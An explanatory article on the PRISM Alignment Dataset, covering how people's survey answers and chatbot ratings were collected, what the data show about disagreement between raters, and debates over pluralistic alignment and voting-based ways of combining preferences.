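# The PRISM Alignment Dataset: whose preferences train language models

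## How the data were collected in late 2023

PRISM is a public dataset about what people want from AI chatbots. It links 1,500 people's survey answers to the scores that most of them later gave to responses from 21 large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Hannah Rose Kirk, then a doctoral student at the University of Oxford, led the project. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team built it.

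AI alignment means steering a system's behaviour towards some set of preferences or values. People's preferences conflict, so it is hard to say whose should be used. In free-text responses, some PRISM participants wanted an AI that "is human-like", while others wanted one that "doesn't pretend to be human". Pluralistic alignment means designing AI to serve people whose values and preferences differ or conflict, which requires knowing who wants what. Until 2023, the data used to train chatbots mostly lacked this information.

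### How ratings train a model

A language model first learns to continue text. This training does not make its answers pleasant or useful, so developers collect preference data, which record the answers people chose or rated higher. A rater sees a prompt and a set of answers to it, called candidate responses, and picks or scores them. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these records to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much a person would like a given answer. They then adjust the language model until its answers earn higher predicted scores.

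Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and makes the preferred answers more likely directly. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, a follow-up experiment with 530 of the original participants, give the quantity that DPO minimises:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_1,y_2)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

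Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ is the answer the rater preferred, and *y*₂ is the other answer. The two fractions compare the model in training, π, with the model it started from, π_SFT. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the new model may differ from the starting model. Training lowers the total by making *y*₁ more likely than it was at the start and *y*₂ less likely.

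The formula has no term for the rater. Suppose that seven in ten raters prefer the first answer to a question about abortion and three prefer the second. The loss for that pair is smallest when the σ term equals 0.7, so the model leans towards the first answer for everybody. The seven and the three might belong to two communities with settled, opposed views, or all ten might have no firm view and answer differently next week. The model would lean by the same amount in both cases, even though they are very different for pluralistic alignment.

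Most datasets at the time recorded only a binary choice, A or B, so a near-tie looked the same as a strong dislike. The pools of raters were also small. Kirk and colleagues tabulated the raters behind five early and widely known studies. Bai and colleagues drew more than 80% of their feedback from 28 people, all in the United States. Ouyang and colleagues used 40 people, and of those who reported where they lived, 22% were in the Philippines and 22% in Bangladesh. Glaese and colleagues had demographic details for 533 raters, all in the United Kingdom. *How we can better align Large Language Models with diverse humans* (Kirk and Hale, 2024) describes a review of 95 papers that also found small groups who do not necessarily represent anyone beyond themselves. Its example of the result is a chatbot that assumes a big white dress and roses when a user wants help with a wedding.

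The third gap was that few datasets included an identifier for each rater, and fewer included any information about the rater's background. There were partial exceptions, such as DICES, which gives demographics for several raters per conversation, but Kirk's team believed PRISM was the first dataset to link preference ratings to detailed survey responses.

### The survey

Data collection ran from 22 November to 22 December 2023. Adult participants received £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average. They began with a short explanation of what a language model is and then answered questions about their own use of one. Of all participants, 84% had used a language model, either directly or inside another product, but only 7% reported using one every day.

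Next, each participant wrote two to five sentences telling an imaginary AI how to behave. The researchers call this text a "constitution", after the written principles that some developers use to train models. The constitutions averaged 46 words, and "factual" was by far the most common descriptive word. Participants also wrote a text of about the same length on their own values and guiding principles, often mentioning honesty, hard work and empathy.

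Participants then used sliders to mark how far they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses", and the software stored each answer on a scale from 0 to 100. These answers, given before participants talked to any model, are the stated preferences in PRISM. Helpfulness and factuality both averaged 89, with fairly little spread. The statement that an AI should reflect "my values or cultural perspectives" averaged 54, with answers ranging widely on either side.

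The survey ended with standard demographic questions. Participants described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, since no fixed list would fit a global sample, and gave 264 distinct answers for ethnicity alone. The team first used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to sort the answers into groups. It made errors, such as labelling "american" as "white", so two of the researchers checked every label by hand. The released data include both the original answers and the groups.

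### One conversation, step by step

The second stage took place in a purpose-built chat interface. The researchers asked each participant to have six conversations: two unguided ones on any topic, two about something important to them or reflecting their values, and two about something controversial in their community, culture or country. For each conversation, the participant chose the type and then wrote an opening message.

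A participant who chooses controversy might type "What do you think about China's implementation of communism?", a question a real participant asked. The software sends the question to four of the 21 models, picked at random. It drops any model that fails or takes more than 30 seconds, so some participants see fewer than four answers. Participants don't know which model wrote which answer. They rate each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software records the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but hides the number so that participants do not anchor on their earlier scores.

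Suppose the four scores are 35, 62, 71 and 88. The participant continues the rest of the conversation with only the model that scored 88. A random draw settles ties. After the participant replies, the model gives two answers, with enough randomness in its word choice that they differ, and the participant scores both. Participants had to complete at least one such extra turn, and the average conversation had 3.4 turns.

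These scores are PRISM's contextual preferences, the ratings people gave to answers during their conversations. There are 68,371 of them, from 8,011 conversations with 27,172 turns in total. Of those turns, 19,161 came after the opening and produced two scores each, or 38,322 scores, which leaves about 30,000 from opening turns. More than half of the scores therefore come from comparisons between answers by the same model, where the texts were more alike and the scores closer together. The opening turns are the most informative about which kind of AI a person prefers.

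After each conversation, participants rated the opening answer they had chosen on seven attributes, including factuality, safety, creativity and fit with their own values. They then used a second set of sliders to rate the same attributes as reasons for their choice, with statements such as "I chose this response because it was well-written". They could mark any item as not applicable. Finally, they wrote feedback on the whole conversation, averaging 29 words, about what was good or missing and what an ideal conversation would have looked like.

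### Why a numerical scale

Kirk and colleagues had three reasons for using a slider instead of the choice between two answers used in most earlier datasets. They thought it would encourage people to answer subjectively. It also captures how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Scores of 90, 88, 87 and 85 produce the same ranking as 90, 20, 15 and 5, but the second set shows a much stronger preference for the top answer. Finally, scores can be converted into rankings, but not the other way round.

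Scores are hard to compare across people, because one person's 70 may be another person's 50. The raw scores cluster at 1, 50 and 100, and 50 is the slider's default position. A common fix is to subtract each person's average score and divide by that person's spread, which removes the difference between generous and harsh raters. But it also removes any real difference between someone whom all 21 models serve well and someone whom they all serve badly, and a pluralist would want to know about the second person.

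Participants' incentives also make the scores harder to interpret. The researchers cannot rule out that a participant gave top marks to an offensive model because they expected a livelier conversation. They concede that it might have been better to have people rank the answers, to collect both rankings and ratings, or to ask what people would pay. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues collected rankings and hypothetical willingness to pay alongside the ratings.

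### The models

The team chose the 21 models in October 2023. Twelve were commercial models from Anthropic, Cohere, OpenAI, Google and the German company Aleph Alpha, and nine were open models that anyone could download. They included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. All 21 are now several generations old, which affects the ratings more than the survey, because participants could rate only behaviour that 2023 models displayed. The developers had also already given the models alignment training, which narrowed the range of behaviour participants saw.

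Each model was instructed to keep its answers to around 50 words, so that participants wouldn't lose patience and length wouldn't distort the scores. Raters tend to reward longer text. But the average answer had 89 words, and a quarter had 128 or more. Some answers broke off mid-sentence when they reached the hard limit on length. The effect of length therefore remains mixed with everything else in the ratings, and any analysis of PRISM has to account for it.

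### Who took part

All participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Of the 1,500 who completed the survey, 1,396 went on to have conversations. The other 104 stopped after the survey, so the data include their stated preferences but no contextual ones. Some participants did not keep to the quota of two conversations per type. Kirk and colleagues count 3,113 unguided conversations, 2,460 about values and 2,438 about controversy. For analyses that need equal numbers of each type, they marked a balanced subset of 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people.

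Recruitment aimed for depth in two countries and breadth elsewhere. For depth, the team used census-representative samples in the UK and the US, the only countries where Prolific offered them. These samples were matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity separately, so a sample could have the right share of women and the right share of over-65s but still too few women over 65. They were not matched on education, income or politics. The team aimed for 300 people per country but ended up with 341 in the UK and 386 in the US, partly because two cyberattacks on the interface threw people out mid-task, and many came back after Prolific had replaced them. After comparing the samples with census figures, the researchers marked smaller, rebalanced subsets of 243 people in the UK and 230 in the US, which still have too few older Britons and too many white Americans.

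To broaden the sample, the researchers ran separate studies for other countries, bringing the total to 33 with the UK and the US. They spread places across world regions and balanced men and women where numbers allowed. Prolific's membership limited whom they could recruit. Every eligible worker in Africa lived in South Africa, and the study for Iceland recruited one person.

The dataset's best-known figure, 75 countries, refers to countries of birth. Participants lived in 38 countries. Both totals appear to be one too high because they count people who preferred not to say as an additional country. The published table names 74 countries of birth and 37 of residence. India is on the list because nine participants were born there, although none lived there at the time. Twenty-three countries have a single participant each, while the US and the UK account for 48% of participants by residence.

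The regional labels need similar care. The "Middle East" group consists of 50 people, 94% of them from Israel, so a finding about the Middle East in PRISM is in practice a finding about Israelis who do online studies in English. Across the whole sample:

- 65% of participants described themselves as white;
- 59% had a university degree;
- half were under 35, and 7% were 65 or older;
- about three-quarters were born in Europe, North America, Australia or New Zealand.

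Participants had to be fluent in English, and 99% of the text is in English, which may be the most serious limit on the dataset's claim to cultural breadth. A Chilean who is paid to write to a chatbot in English on a laptop is not typical of Chileans. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and their pool is still far broader than the five earlier ones they compared it with. The sample can be used to study differences between individuals, or between large groups in the UK and the US, but it includes only a handful of people from most other countries.

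### Privacy, release and reception

The data are sensitive because they link conversations about abortion, faith and marriage to each participant's age, religion and country. Participants consented to public release and had 14 days to withdraw their data. The files identify each person only by a pseudonymous code. Software searched the texts for personal details and flagged 167 that participants had written; the researchers read all of them and found no personal information. The terms of use forbid attempts to identify participants, who can still ask for their data to be removed. The researchers acknowledge that some risk remains, and it is presumably greatest for people who are the only participant from their country.

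The team left offensive content in the dataset so that others could study how models respond to it. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 634 of the 106,554 texts, or 0.6%. The paper's main text gives 0.06%, which does not match its table. The tool misses some offensive content, so the true share may be higher.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues posted a preprint on 24 April 2024 under an earlier title, *The PRISM Alignment Project*. The data are free to download from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and datasets. Anyone may reuse the human-written text, even commercially, if they credit the source. The models' answers are licensed only for non-commercial use and are also subject to the terms of the companies that made the models. Since DPO trains on the answers, a company that wanted to use PRISM in a product would face these restrictions.

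NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, named the paper the best in its Datasets and Benchmarks track in December 2024. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Awards*, Cuturi, Belgrave and colleagues (2024) credited it with "high societal value" and with enabling research on pluralism and disagreement in human feedback.

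## What the 2024 analysis found about disagreement

Survey participants mostly agreed on the basics but differed over whether an AI should reflect their own values. The table gives the average and standard deviation for each of the eight statements. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average.

| An AI should... | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| be helpful and relevant | 89 | 14 |
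| be factual and informative | 89 | 16 |
| be well written and coherent | 87 | 16 |
| be safe | 80 | 25 |
| summarise several viewpoints | 76 | 20 |
| be creative and inspiring | 70 | 22 |
| learn from conversations and feel personal | 68 | 25 |
| reflect my values or culture | 54 | 26 |

Kirk and colleagues describe the answers, which averaged 54, as close to a bell curve, so many people were lukewarm and fewer held strong views either way, rather than splitting into two opposed camps. Answers on safety varied almost as much. Several participants described existing safety measures as censorship in free-text comments, which may explain some of the variation. People who agree on a general aim can also want different things in practice. For example, one participant asked for sensitivity to indigenous views, while another wanted an AI that reflects Western cultural norms.

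The importance people gave an attribute in the survey correlated only weakly with the weight they later gave it when explaining their choices. They may have misjudged what they care about, or attributes such as safety may never have come up in their conversations.

### Who raises which topics

The first of three case studies was about whether different people start different conversations. Software turned each of the 8,011 opening prompts into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings had similar lists, and then searched for dense groups of at least 80 prompts. It found 22 topics covering about 70% of the prompts, and the rest fitted no group. The largest topic was managing relationships, and the smallest, with 84 prompts, was global wars.

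For each topic, the researchers ran a regression to estimate how the chance of raising it varies with gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity, religion and type of conversation. Each coefficient is the difference in that chance between one group and a reference group, with the other characteristics held fixed. A coefficient of 0.02 for women would mean that women were two percentage points more likely than otherwise similar men to raise the topic.

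The topics participants raised depended strongly on the type of conversation. When they chose the controversial type, they tended to raise abortion, gender or the Israel–Palestine conflict. When they chose the values type, they discussed relationships, job searches and religion. Unguided conversations were often about recipes or travel. Climate change was the only topic not significantly linked to conversation type.

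Participants' demographics predicted the topics they raised, but only weakly. Of 638 demographic coefficients, 73 (11%) were significant at the 99% level, compared with about six expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. People over 55 asked more about elections and travel than those under 25, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from almost any other region. Yet even with conversation type included, the regressions explained only 3% of the variation in topic choice on average, and 11% at most. This is partly because each topic is rare, which makes it hard to predict from any variables.

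The regressions also can't separate characteristics that occur together. Participants from the "Middle East" were much more likely to raise the Israel–Palestine conflict, but nearly all of them were Israelis and 57% described themselves as Jewish. Nationality, religion or ethnicity could account for the effect.

In a finer analysis of nearly identical prompts, the researchers linked any two prompts whose meanings were very close and found 273 small groups, which they call neighbourhoods. The neighbourhoods average 3.8 prompts each, so together they hold about 13% of all prompts. The researchers' table gives this share as 3.4%, but that figure is the number of neighbourhoods divided by the number of prompts.

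The 2024 analysis measured how mixed each neighbourhood's contributors were in gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region, and compared the result with random groups of the same size. It found that 84% of neighbourhoods were at least as mixed as chance predicts. The test is weak for groups of two or three people, since random groups that small are often uniform too. But the larger neighbourhoods, on abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict, included people from many countries. The largest uniform neighbourhoods concerned national politics, such as gun laws among mostly white Americans, or Brexit and Scottish independence among white Britons.

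### The same question, different scores

One neighbourhood consists of 14 prompts asking "Does God exist?", with small differences in spelling. Seven of the people who wrote them were religious and seven were not, and they came from every region. Flan-T5, an open model from Google, gave three people the same one-word answer, "yes". One scored it 71 and the other two scored it 17.

Kirk and colleagues do not list the three raters' religions, so we can't tell whether those scores divide believers from atheists, and a believer may also dislike a one-word answer. A less weighty prompt produced an even larger gap. Eight people typed "hello", received the same greeting, and scored it from 21 to 100. Few people have strong views about a greeting, so some of this gap must come from how people use the slider.

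In the 40 cases where different people rated the same answer to the same prompt, the highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. In 44 cases, one person received identical answers, usually from two versions of the same model, and the scores differed by an average of 6 points and a median of 1. So the differences between people are much larger than the imprecision of the slider. But the identical answers nearly always appeared together on one screen, which makes consistency easy, so these cases don't show whether a person would give the same score a week later.

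Even so, some people were inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a search of PRISM for large reversals. The search found a different set of 44 cases, in which one person scored the same answer from the same model 15 to 90 points apart. Because the search kept only gaps of at least 15 points, it shows that such reversals happen but not how common they are.

### Who prefers which model

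The second case study ranked the 21 models and checked whether the ranking changed depending on which people and conversations were included. It used only opening turns from the balanced subset of 1,246 people. Four answers to a prompt gave six head-to-head comparisons. The answer with the higher score won unless the two scores were within five points, which counted as a tie and gave each side one win.

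To turn these wins into a ranking, Kirk and colleagues used Pairwise Rank Centrality, a relative of the method Google developed to rank web pages. In an invented example with three models, A beats B in 60% of comparisons, A beats C in 70%, and B beats C in 55%. A community using A is offered either B or C, with equal chance, and switches with a probability equal to that model's win rate against A. It therefore moves to B with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, to C with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and otherwise stays with A.

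If this goes on for long enough, the share of time spent with each model settles down. Those shares are the scores, here about 0.48 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.22 for C. At these values the community leaves A as often as it arrives there from B and C:

$$0.48 \times (0.20 + 0.15) \approx 0.30 \times 0.30 + 0.22 \times 0.35$$

A model gains more from beating a strong rival than a weak one, because the community spends more time with the strong rival. The order of the comparisons doesn't matter, unlike in the simplest version of Elo, the chess rating system.

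Command, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, came first overall. Google's PaLM 2 was second and Anthropic's Claude Instant third. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, came fourth, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo (fifth) and GPT-4 (ninth).

The models' ranking changed with the type of conversation. Zephyr-7B did well on controversial subjects and worse in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Kirk and colleagues found that, depending on the type, Zephyr-7B placed between two places above its overall rank and five below it, and Claude 2 between six above and one below. The ranking also changed by region. PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, Llama 2 7B fell seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa.

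### Whether the regional shifts exceed chance

Kirk and colleagues give no margins of error for the regional ranks, but their appendix allows a rough check of how reliable those ranks are. They drew random samples of different sizes from the whole pool, ignoring region, and recalculated the scores 1,000 times. With 500 people the ranking was fairly stable. With 100, the top ten models were hard to tell apart, and with 10 almost any model could rank highly.

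PRISM has 118 participants born in Africa and 60 born in Asia. If they dropped out of the balanced subset at the same rate as everyone else, it includes about 100 people born in Africa and 50 born in Asia. A random sample of 50 people contains only about seven comparisons for each pair of models and 48 scored answers per model. By a rough calculation, chance alone would typically move a model's win rate by about five percentage points in a sample of 50 and about four in a sample of 100.

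Models in the middle of the ranking have similar win rates, so a change of a few percentage points can move a model several places. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which are seven places apart overall, had average win rates of 45% and 35% against a shared set of rivals. A seven-place shift therefore takes a change of about ten points, or two to three times the typical chance movement. That would be fairly good evidence of a real regional difference for a single comparison chosen in advance. But 21 models in seven regions give 147 possible shifts, and the paper highlights some of the largest. A few large shifts would appear even if people in every region had the same preferences.

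The shifts in Asia and Africa may therefore be noise. The American result is more believable because it comes from a larger group, 338 people born in the United States, although other models came close to PaLM 2 there too. Anyone could test these shifts with the public data by shuffling the region labels among participants and counting how often shifts this large appear.

### A different ranking from Chatbot Arena

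A firmer result comes from comparing PRISM with Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The two datasets share 14 models. These are some of the average win rates that Kirk and colleagues calculated:

| Model | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 42% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35% | 44% |
| Claude Instant | 50% | 39% |
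| Zephyr-7B | 50% | 30% |
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 27% |

Ties lower every model's win rate, and 31% of comparisons in Chatbot Arena were ties, against 20% in PRISM. This difference makes the average model's win rate about five percentage points higher in PRISM, so it can't explain why the OpenAI models did worse there. The contrast also held when the researchers took equal numbers of comparisons for each pair of models and resampled them 1,000 times.

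*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* suggests that its results could differ from Chatbot Arena's because of the prompts, the people or the incentives. Chatbot Arena's users ask for more help with coding and other tasks, while PRISM steered people towards values and controversial topics. PRISM's instruction to models to answer in about 50 words may also have mattered, since models that followed it lost the advantage of longer answers.

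Style had some effect on scores. The researchers ran a regression on about 30,000 opening answers and found that, with the other features held fixed:

- an extra 100 characters added 2.7 points;
- a list added 7 points, but line breaks cost 11;
- a stock refusal such as "I cannot engage with" cost 9 points;
- a reminder that the speaker is an AI without opinions cost 2.

The 2024 analysis also found that when at least one answer contained a refusal, participants chose an answer without one 73% of the time. If one answer in four is a refusal, picking at random avoids it 75% of the time, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

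All these features together explained only 6% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.06). The other 94% can't be attributed to people's values alone, because the regression left out who the rater was, which model wrote the answer and what the question was, and some of the variation is noise.

### Who gains when one group picks the model

The third case study examined how a small group's decisions affect everyone else. The researchers let each group pick its favourite from the 21 existing models, which was cheaper than the ideal method of training a separate model on each group's feedback.

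For a panel of 100 American men, for example, the computer draws 100 men at random from the US sample, finds the model they rated highest on average, and checks how well that model suits other people, such as everyone in the sample who is not a man. It repeats the draw many times because different panels pick different models.

Kirk and colleagues measured welfare, meaning how well a model suits people, in two ways. The mean rating is a person's average opening score for the model, averaged across the population. The mean choice is how often a person rated the model highest when its answer was among those shown, also averaged across the population. The results were similar on both measures, although only the mean rating requires a score of 70 to mean the same thing to everyone.

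The 2024 analysis compared panels using first-order stochastic dominance. One way of drawing a panel dominates another if, for every level of welfare, it is at least as likely to reach that level. This is a stricter standard than having a higher average.

The risk of picking a model with lower average welfare rose as the panel shrank from 100 people to 50, 20 and 10. Panels drawn from one group tended to serve people outside that group worse, and a panel of men served the US sample as a whole worse than a representative panel of the same size did.

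When the researchers measured welfare across the whole US sample, the panel of 100 white people appeared to dominate the representative panel, but non-white people were worse off under it. White participants form most of the sample, so a small gain for them can raise the average despite a larger loss for others. A developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the white panel and missed that loss.

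The choice of raters can change which model wins and who benefits. Two groups can differ on average while each contains nearly the full range of opinion, so a difference between groups doesn't mean that white participants, or men, all wanted the same thing. The US sample is also small, and Kirk and colleagues warn that some of the differences could come from noise in how well it represents each group.

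By the mean choice measure, the best model for the US sample was the top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three random rivals, compared with 25% if people picked at random. The figure could only be lower against all 20 rivals at once. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone's preferences.

The 45% doesn't establish that conclusion, though it is plausible. Even if everyone had identical tastes, the best model would still lose many rounds, perhaps more than half, if the quality of each model's answers varied from one prompt to the next. Someone who prefers another answer also isn't necessarily dissatisfied, since they might score the two answers 88 and 85. The differences between the scores people gave to identical answers are better evidence of disagreement, even though there are few such cases.

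### Topic, model and person

PRISM's software picked the models at random, so comparisons between models across the whole sample are fair. But participants picked their own topics, so comparisons between groups are much harder to interpret. The researchers give the example that men might ask more about aliens, a subject GPT-4 might handle badly. Men would then give GPT-4 lower scores even if they judged every answer the same way women did. PaLM 2's fall in the US could likewise reflect either Americans' tastes or the topics they chose.

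The balanced subset evens out the three types of conversation but not the topics within them. Kirk and colleagues also compared men's and women's scores for the same model on the same topic, but many of these comparisons included very few people. Women rated Llama 2 13B's answers about travel 39 points higher than men did, but only 18 people had rated them. On managing relationships, where each model had between 81 and 173 raters, the gap was never more than 11 points.

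In the third case study, a panel of men may also pick a different model either because men like different answers or because they had different conversations, and the researchers say they can't tell which from the experiment. Isolating the effect of culture would require people from different countries to rate the same answers to the same prompts. PRISM contains only 40 cases of different people rating an identical answer to an identical prompt, and many of those are greetings.

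## Arguments for pluralistic alignment and the problem of similar answers

PRISM appeared during a debate about what developers should do when people give conflicting feedback. Two months earlier, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) had set out three things that "pluralistic" could mean for a language model in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. In the same month as PRISM, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should borrow from voting theory. Both proposals need data on who prefers what, and PRISM supplied some of this data.

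### Three forms of pluralism

Under Overton pluralism, a model asked whether assisted dying should be legal lays out the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and deciding badly leads to false balance, where a fringe view gets as much space as a well-supported one.

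PRISM gives modest help in deciding which views a balanced answer should cover. Its conversations show what people ask about contested subjects, and its survey shows fairly strong support for answers that summarise several viewpoints. But participants scored whole answers, so a high score for a balanced answer doesn't show which views it needed to include.

Under steerable pluralism, the model answers from a specified perspective, such as Catholic teaching or utilitarianism. Developers must decide which perspectives to allow, and broad labels can lead to stereotyping, since two Catholics may disagree about assisted dying. PRISM is best suited to steerable pluralism because developers can use its detailed profiles to try to steer a model towards a person's perspective, not just a group label.

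Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60% of Britons favoured legalisation, about 60% of the model's answers would be in favour. This is useful for simulating opinion surveys but less obviously so for giving advice, because each user sees only one answer and harmful views would appear in proportion to their popularity.

To build or test such a model, a developer needs many people's responses to the same question. PRISM usually has one rater per prompt, because participants wrote their own prompts. Even the 14 people who asked "Does God exist?" saw different selections of answers, and they rated the models' answers rather than giving their own. A developer could pool similar prompts, but would have to assume that differences in wording and in the answers shown don't matter. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026),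 a survey of the field, adds that researchers need repeated observations to separate disagreement between people from change within one person, and PRISM has few of these.

Sorensen and colleagues also found signs that ordinary alignment training makes models less representative. They measured the distance between the distributions of models' and real populations' answers to opinion-survey questions, before and after the training. A distance of 0 means the two distributions match. For Google's Gemma 7B and the US public, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52. It rose for every model they tested on these questions, though only slightly for GPT-3.

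### Voting on answers

Conitzer and colleagues start from the fact that there are many ways to combine conflicting preferences. In their example, 23 people rank three options:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three voting methods produce three different winners from the same rankings. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs uses the head-to-head majorities, which here form a cycle: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It discards the narrowest majority, A's win over B, so B wins.

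Reward models also combine people's preferences, usually without anyone having picked a voting rule. Near-duplicates are common among chatbot answers, and Conitzer and colleagues note that some standard versions of RLHF implicitly use the Borda count, which handles near-duplicates badly. They illustrate the general problem with a simpler rule, under which the option with the most first places wins. If 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one, the Chinese restaurant wins. But if someone lists its two floors as separate options and its supporters split evenly between them, the Indian restaurant wins with 48% against 26% for each floor.

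One of their proposals is to have a jury rank the same candidate responses and then apply an explicit voting rule. PRISM can't support this for most prompts, because it lacks the jury. Another is to train a model that predicts how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer, and to combine its predictions for a representative population:

$$\rho(x,y) = W\big(\psi(x,f_1,y),\ldots,\psi(x,f_N,y)\big)$$

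Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, *f*ᵢ describes person *i*, and ψ is that person's predicted rating. *W* is the rule for combining ratings, and the result ρ serves as the reward in training. PRISM's profiles could supply the descriptions. If *W* is the average, a minority can lose out, as with the all-white panels in the 2024 analysis. If *W* is the minimum, the reward is the worst-off person's predicted rating. The method makes the choice of *W* explicit, but its results can be no better than the predicted ratings.

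*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar welfare rule to the earlier decision of whose preferences to collect. An AI first predicts everyone's choices. The method then allocates a limited budget of human ratings to where they should improve the predictions most, with extra weight for people whose choices the AI predicts badly or for a group the developer wants to prioritise. When the researchers doubled the weight of a group that made up a tenth of the population, and gave no extra weight to badly predicted people, that group received more than a third of the budget and average accuracy fell. They tested the method on invented personas and existing opinion surveys, so its value for a pool like PRISM's is unknown.

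Research on voting and alignment has grown since 2024. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys this work, including proofs that some alignment methods violate basic conditions for combining preferences fairly.

### Whether preferences are the right target

A fair method of combining preferences helps little if preferences are the wrong thing to measure. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests. Some participants, for example, wanted a human-like AI despite evidence that such systems can cause harm. Preferences can also conflict with other people's interests, as when one person wants an "anti-woke" model that argues back and another wants neutrality. The researchers propose being open about individual disagreements before combining ratings, especially where some people are better placed than others to judge a harm.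 This lets others criticize how the ratings are combined, but it doesn't settle whose preferences should count.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values that a score leaves out, and that some values can't be traded off on a single scale. They think an AI should follow norms suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. A developer would then ask people how an assistant should handle a question about abortion, which may differ from asking which answer they liked.

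PRISM contains some material of this kind in participants' written instructions and feedback, although standard DPO uses none of that text. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats the criticism and adds that current methods, even within pluralist frameworks, treat preferences as uniform and unchanging. PRISM avoids treating them as uniform by keeping each person's ratings separate, but it recorded those ratings during a single month. The objection seems stronger against training directly on the scores than against collecting them, because people negotiating rules for an assistant would still want to know how others react to the answers those rules produce.

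Kirk and colleagues also call participation in this kind of work "thin", because the people whose feedback makes RLHF succeed rarely share in the benefits or profits. They add that effective participation requires "being asked and being heard", and that PRISM could guarantee only that participants were asked, since no developer had agreed to act on the results.

People who knew that their scores would shape a product might exaggerate them, though PRISM's participants had little reason to. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a rater who would honestly give an answer 3 out of 10 when two others give it 6. By giving it 0 instead, the rater lowers the average from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6.

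Kirk and colleagues also accept that a group might reach different conclusions after discussion than its members would if asked one at a time. PRISM collected only individual ratings, so it has no data on this. Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by the developer Anthropic, came somewhat closer to group deliberation. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted individually on each other's proposals, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. In 2024 the company added a principle from the project, on disability rights, to the rules for its Claude models. This gave the public some influence on a real product, although Anthropic decided what to adopt.

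### People can only prefer what they are shown

The main technical criticism of PRISM applies even if preferences are the right target for alignment. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that models give such similar answers that raters cannot express many of their preferences. The team, mostly at Meta, first posted the paper in July 2025 and revised it in February 2026.

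One example is a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one about how healing takes time. If all four candidate responses are secular, a religious rater still has to pick one. DPO then trains the model on the difference between two secular answers, which might be only length or tone. Adding religious raters wouldn't help, because they would have the same secular answers to choose from.

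Zhang and colleagues measured the problem using two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and openness to social change. The second runs from survival values, which centre on economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include individual autonomy, tolerance and environmental protection.

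The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose among four answers. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote all four. One was its default answer, and it wrote the other three to represent two opposite values and a balance between them. For about 70% of the prompts, the opposite values came from one of the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, traditional versus secular-rational or survival versus self-expression. A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. A person's position on each dimension was their average score.

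People's positions varied widely within every country, but the countries looked much alike. For everyday prompts like these, steering a model by nationality would therefore achieve little. The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 models, a newer set than PRISM's 21, and had GPT-4o score the answers. In English, nearly all the models fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner. The models' scores matched only 41% of human preference scores.

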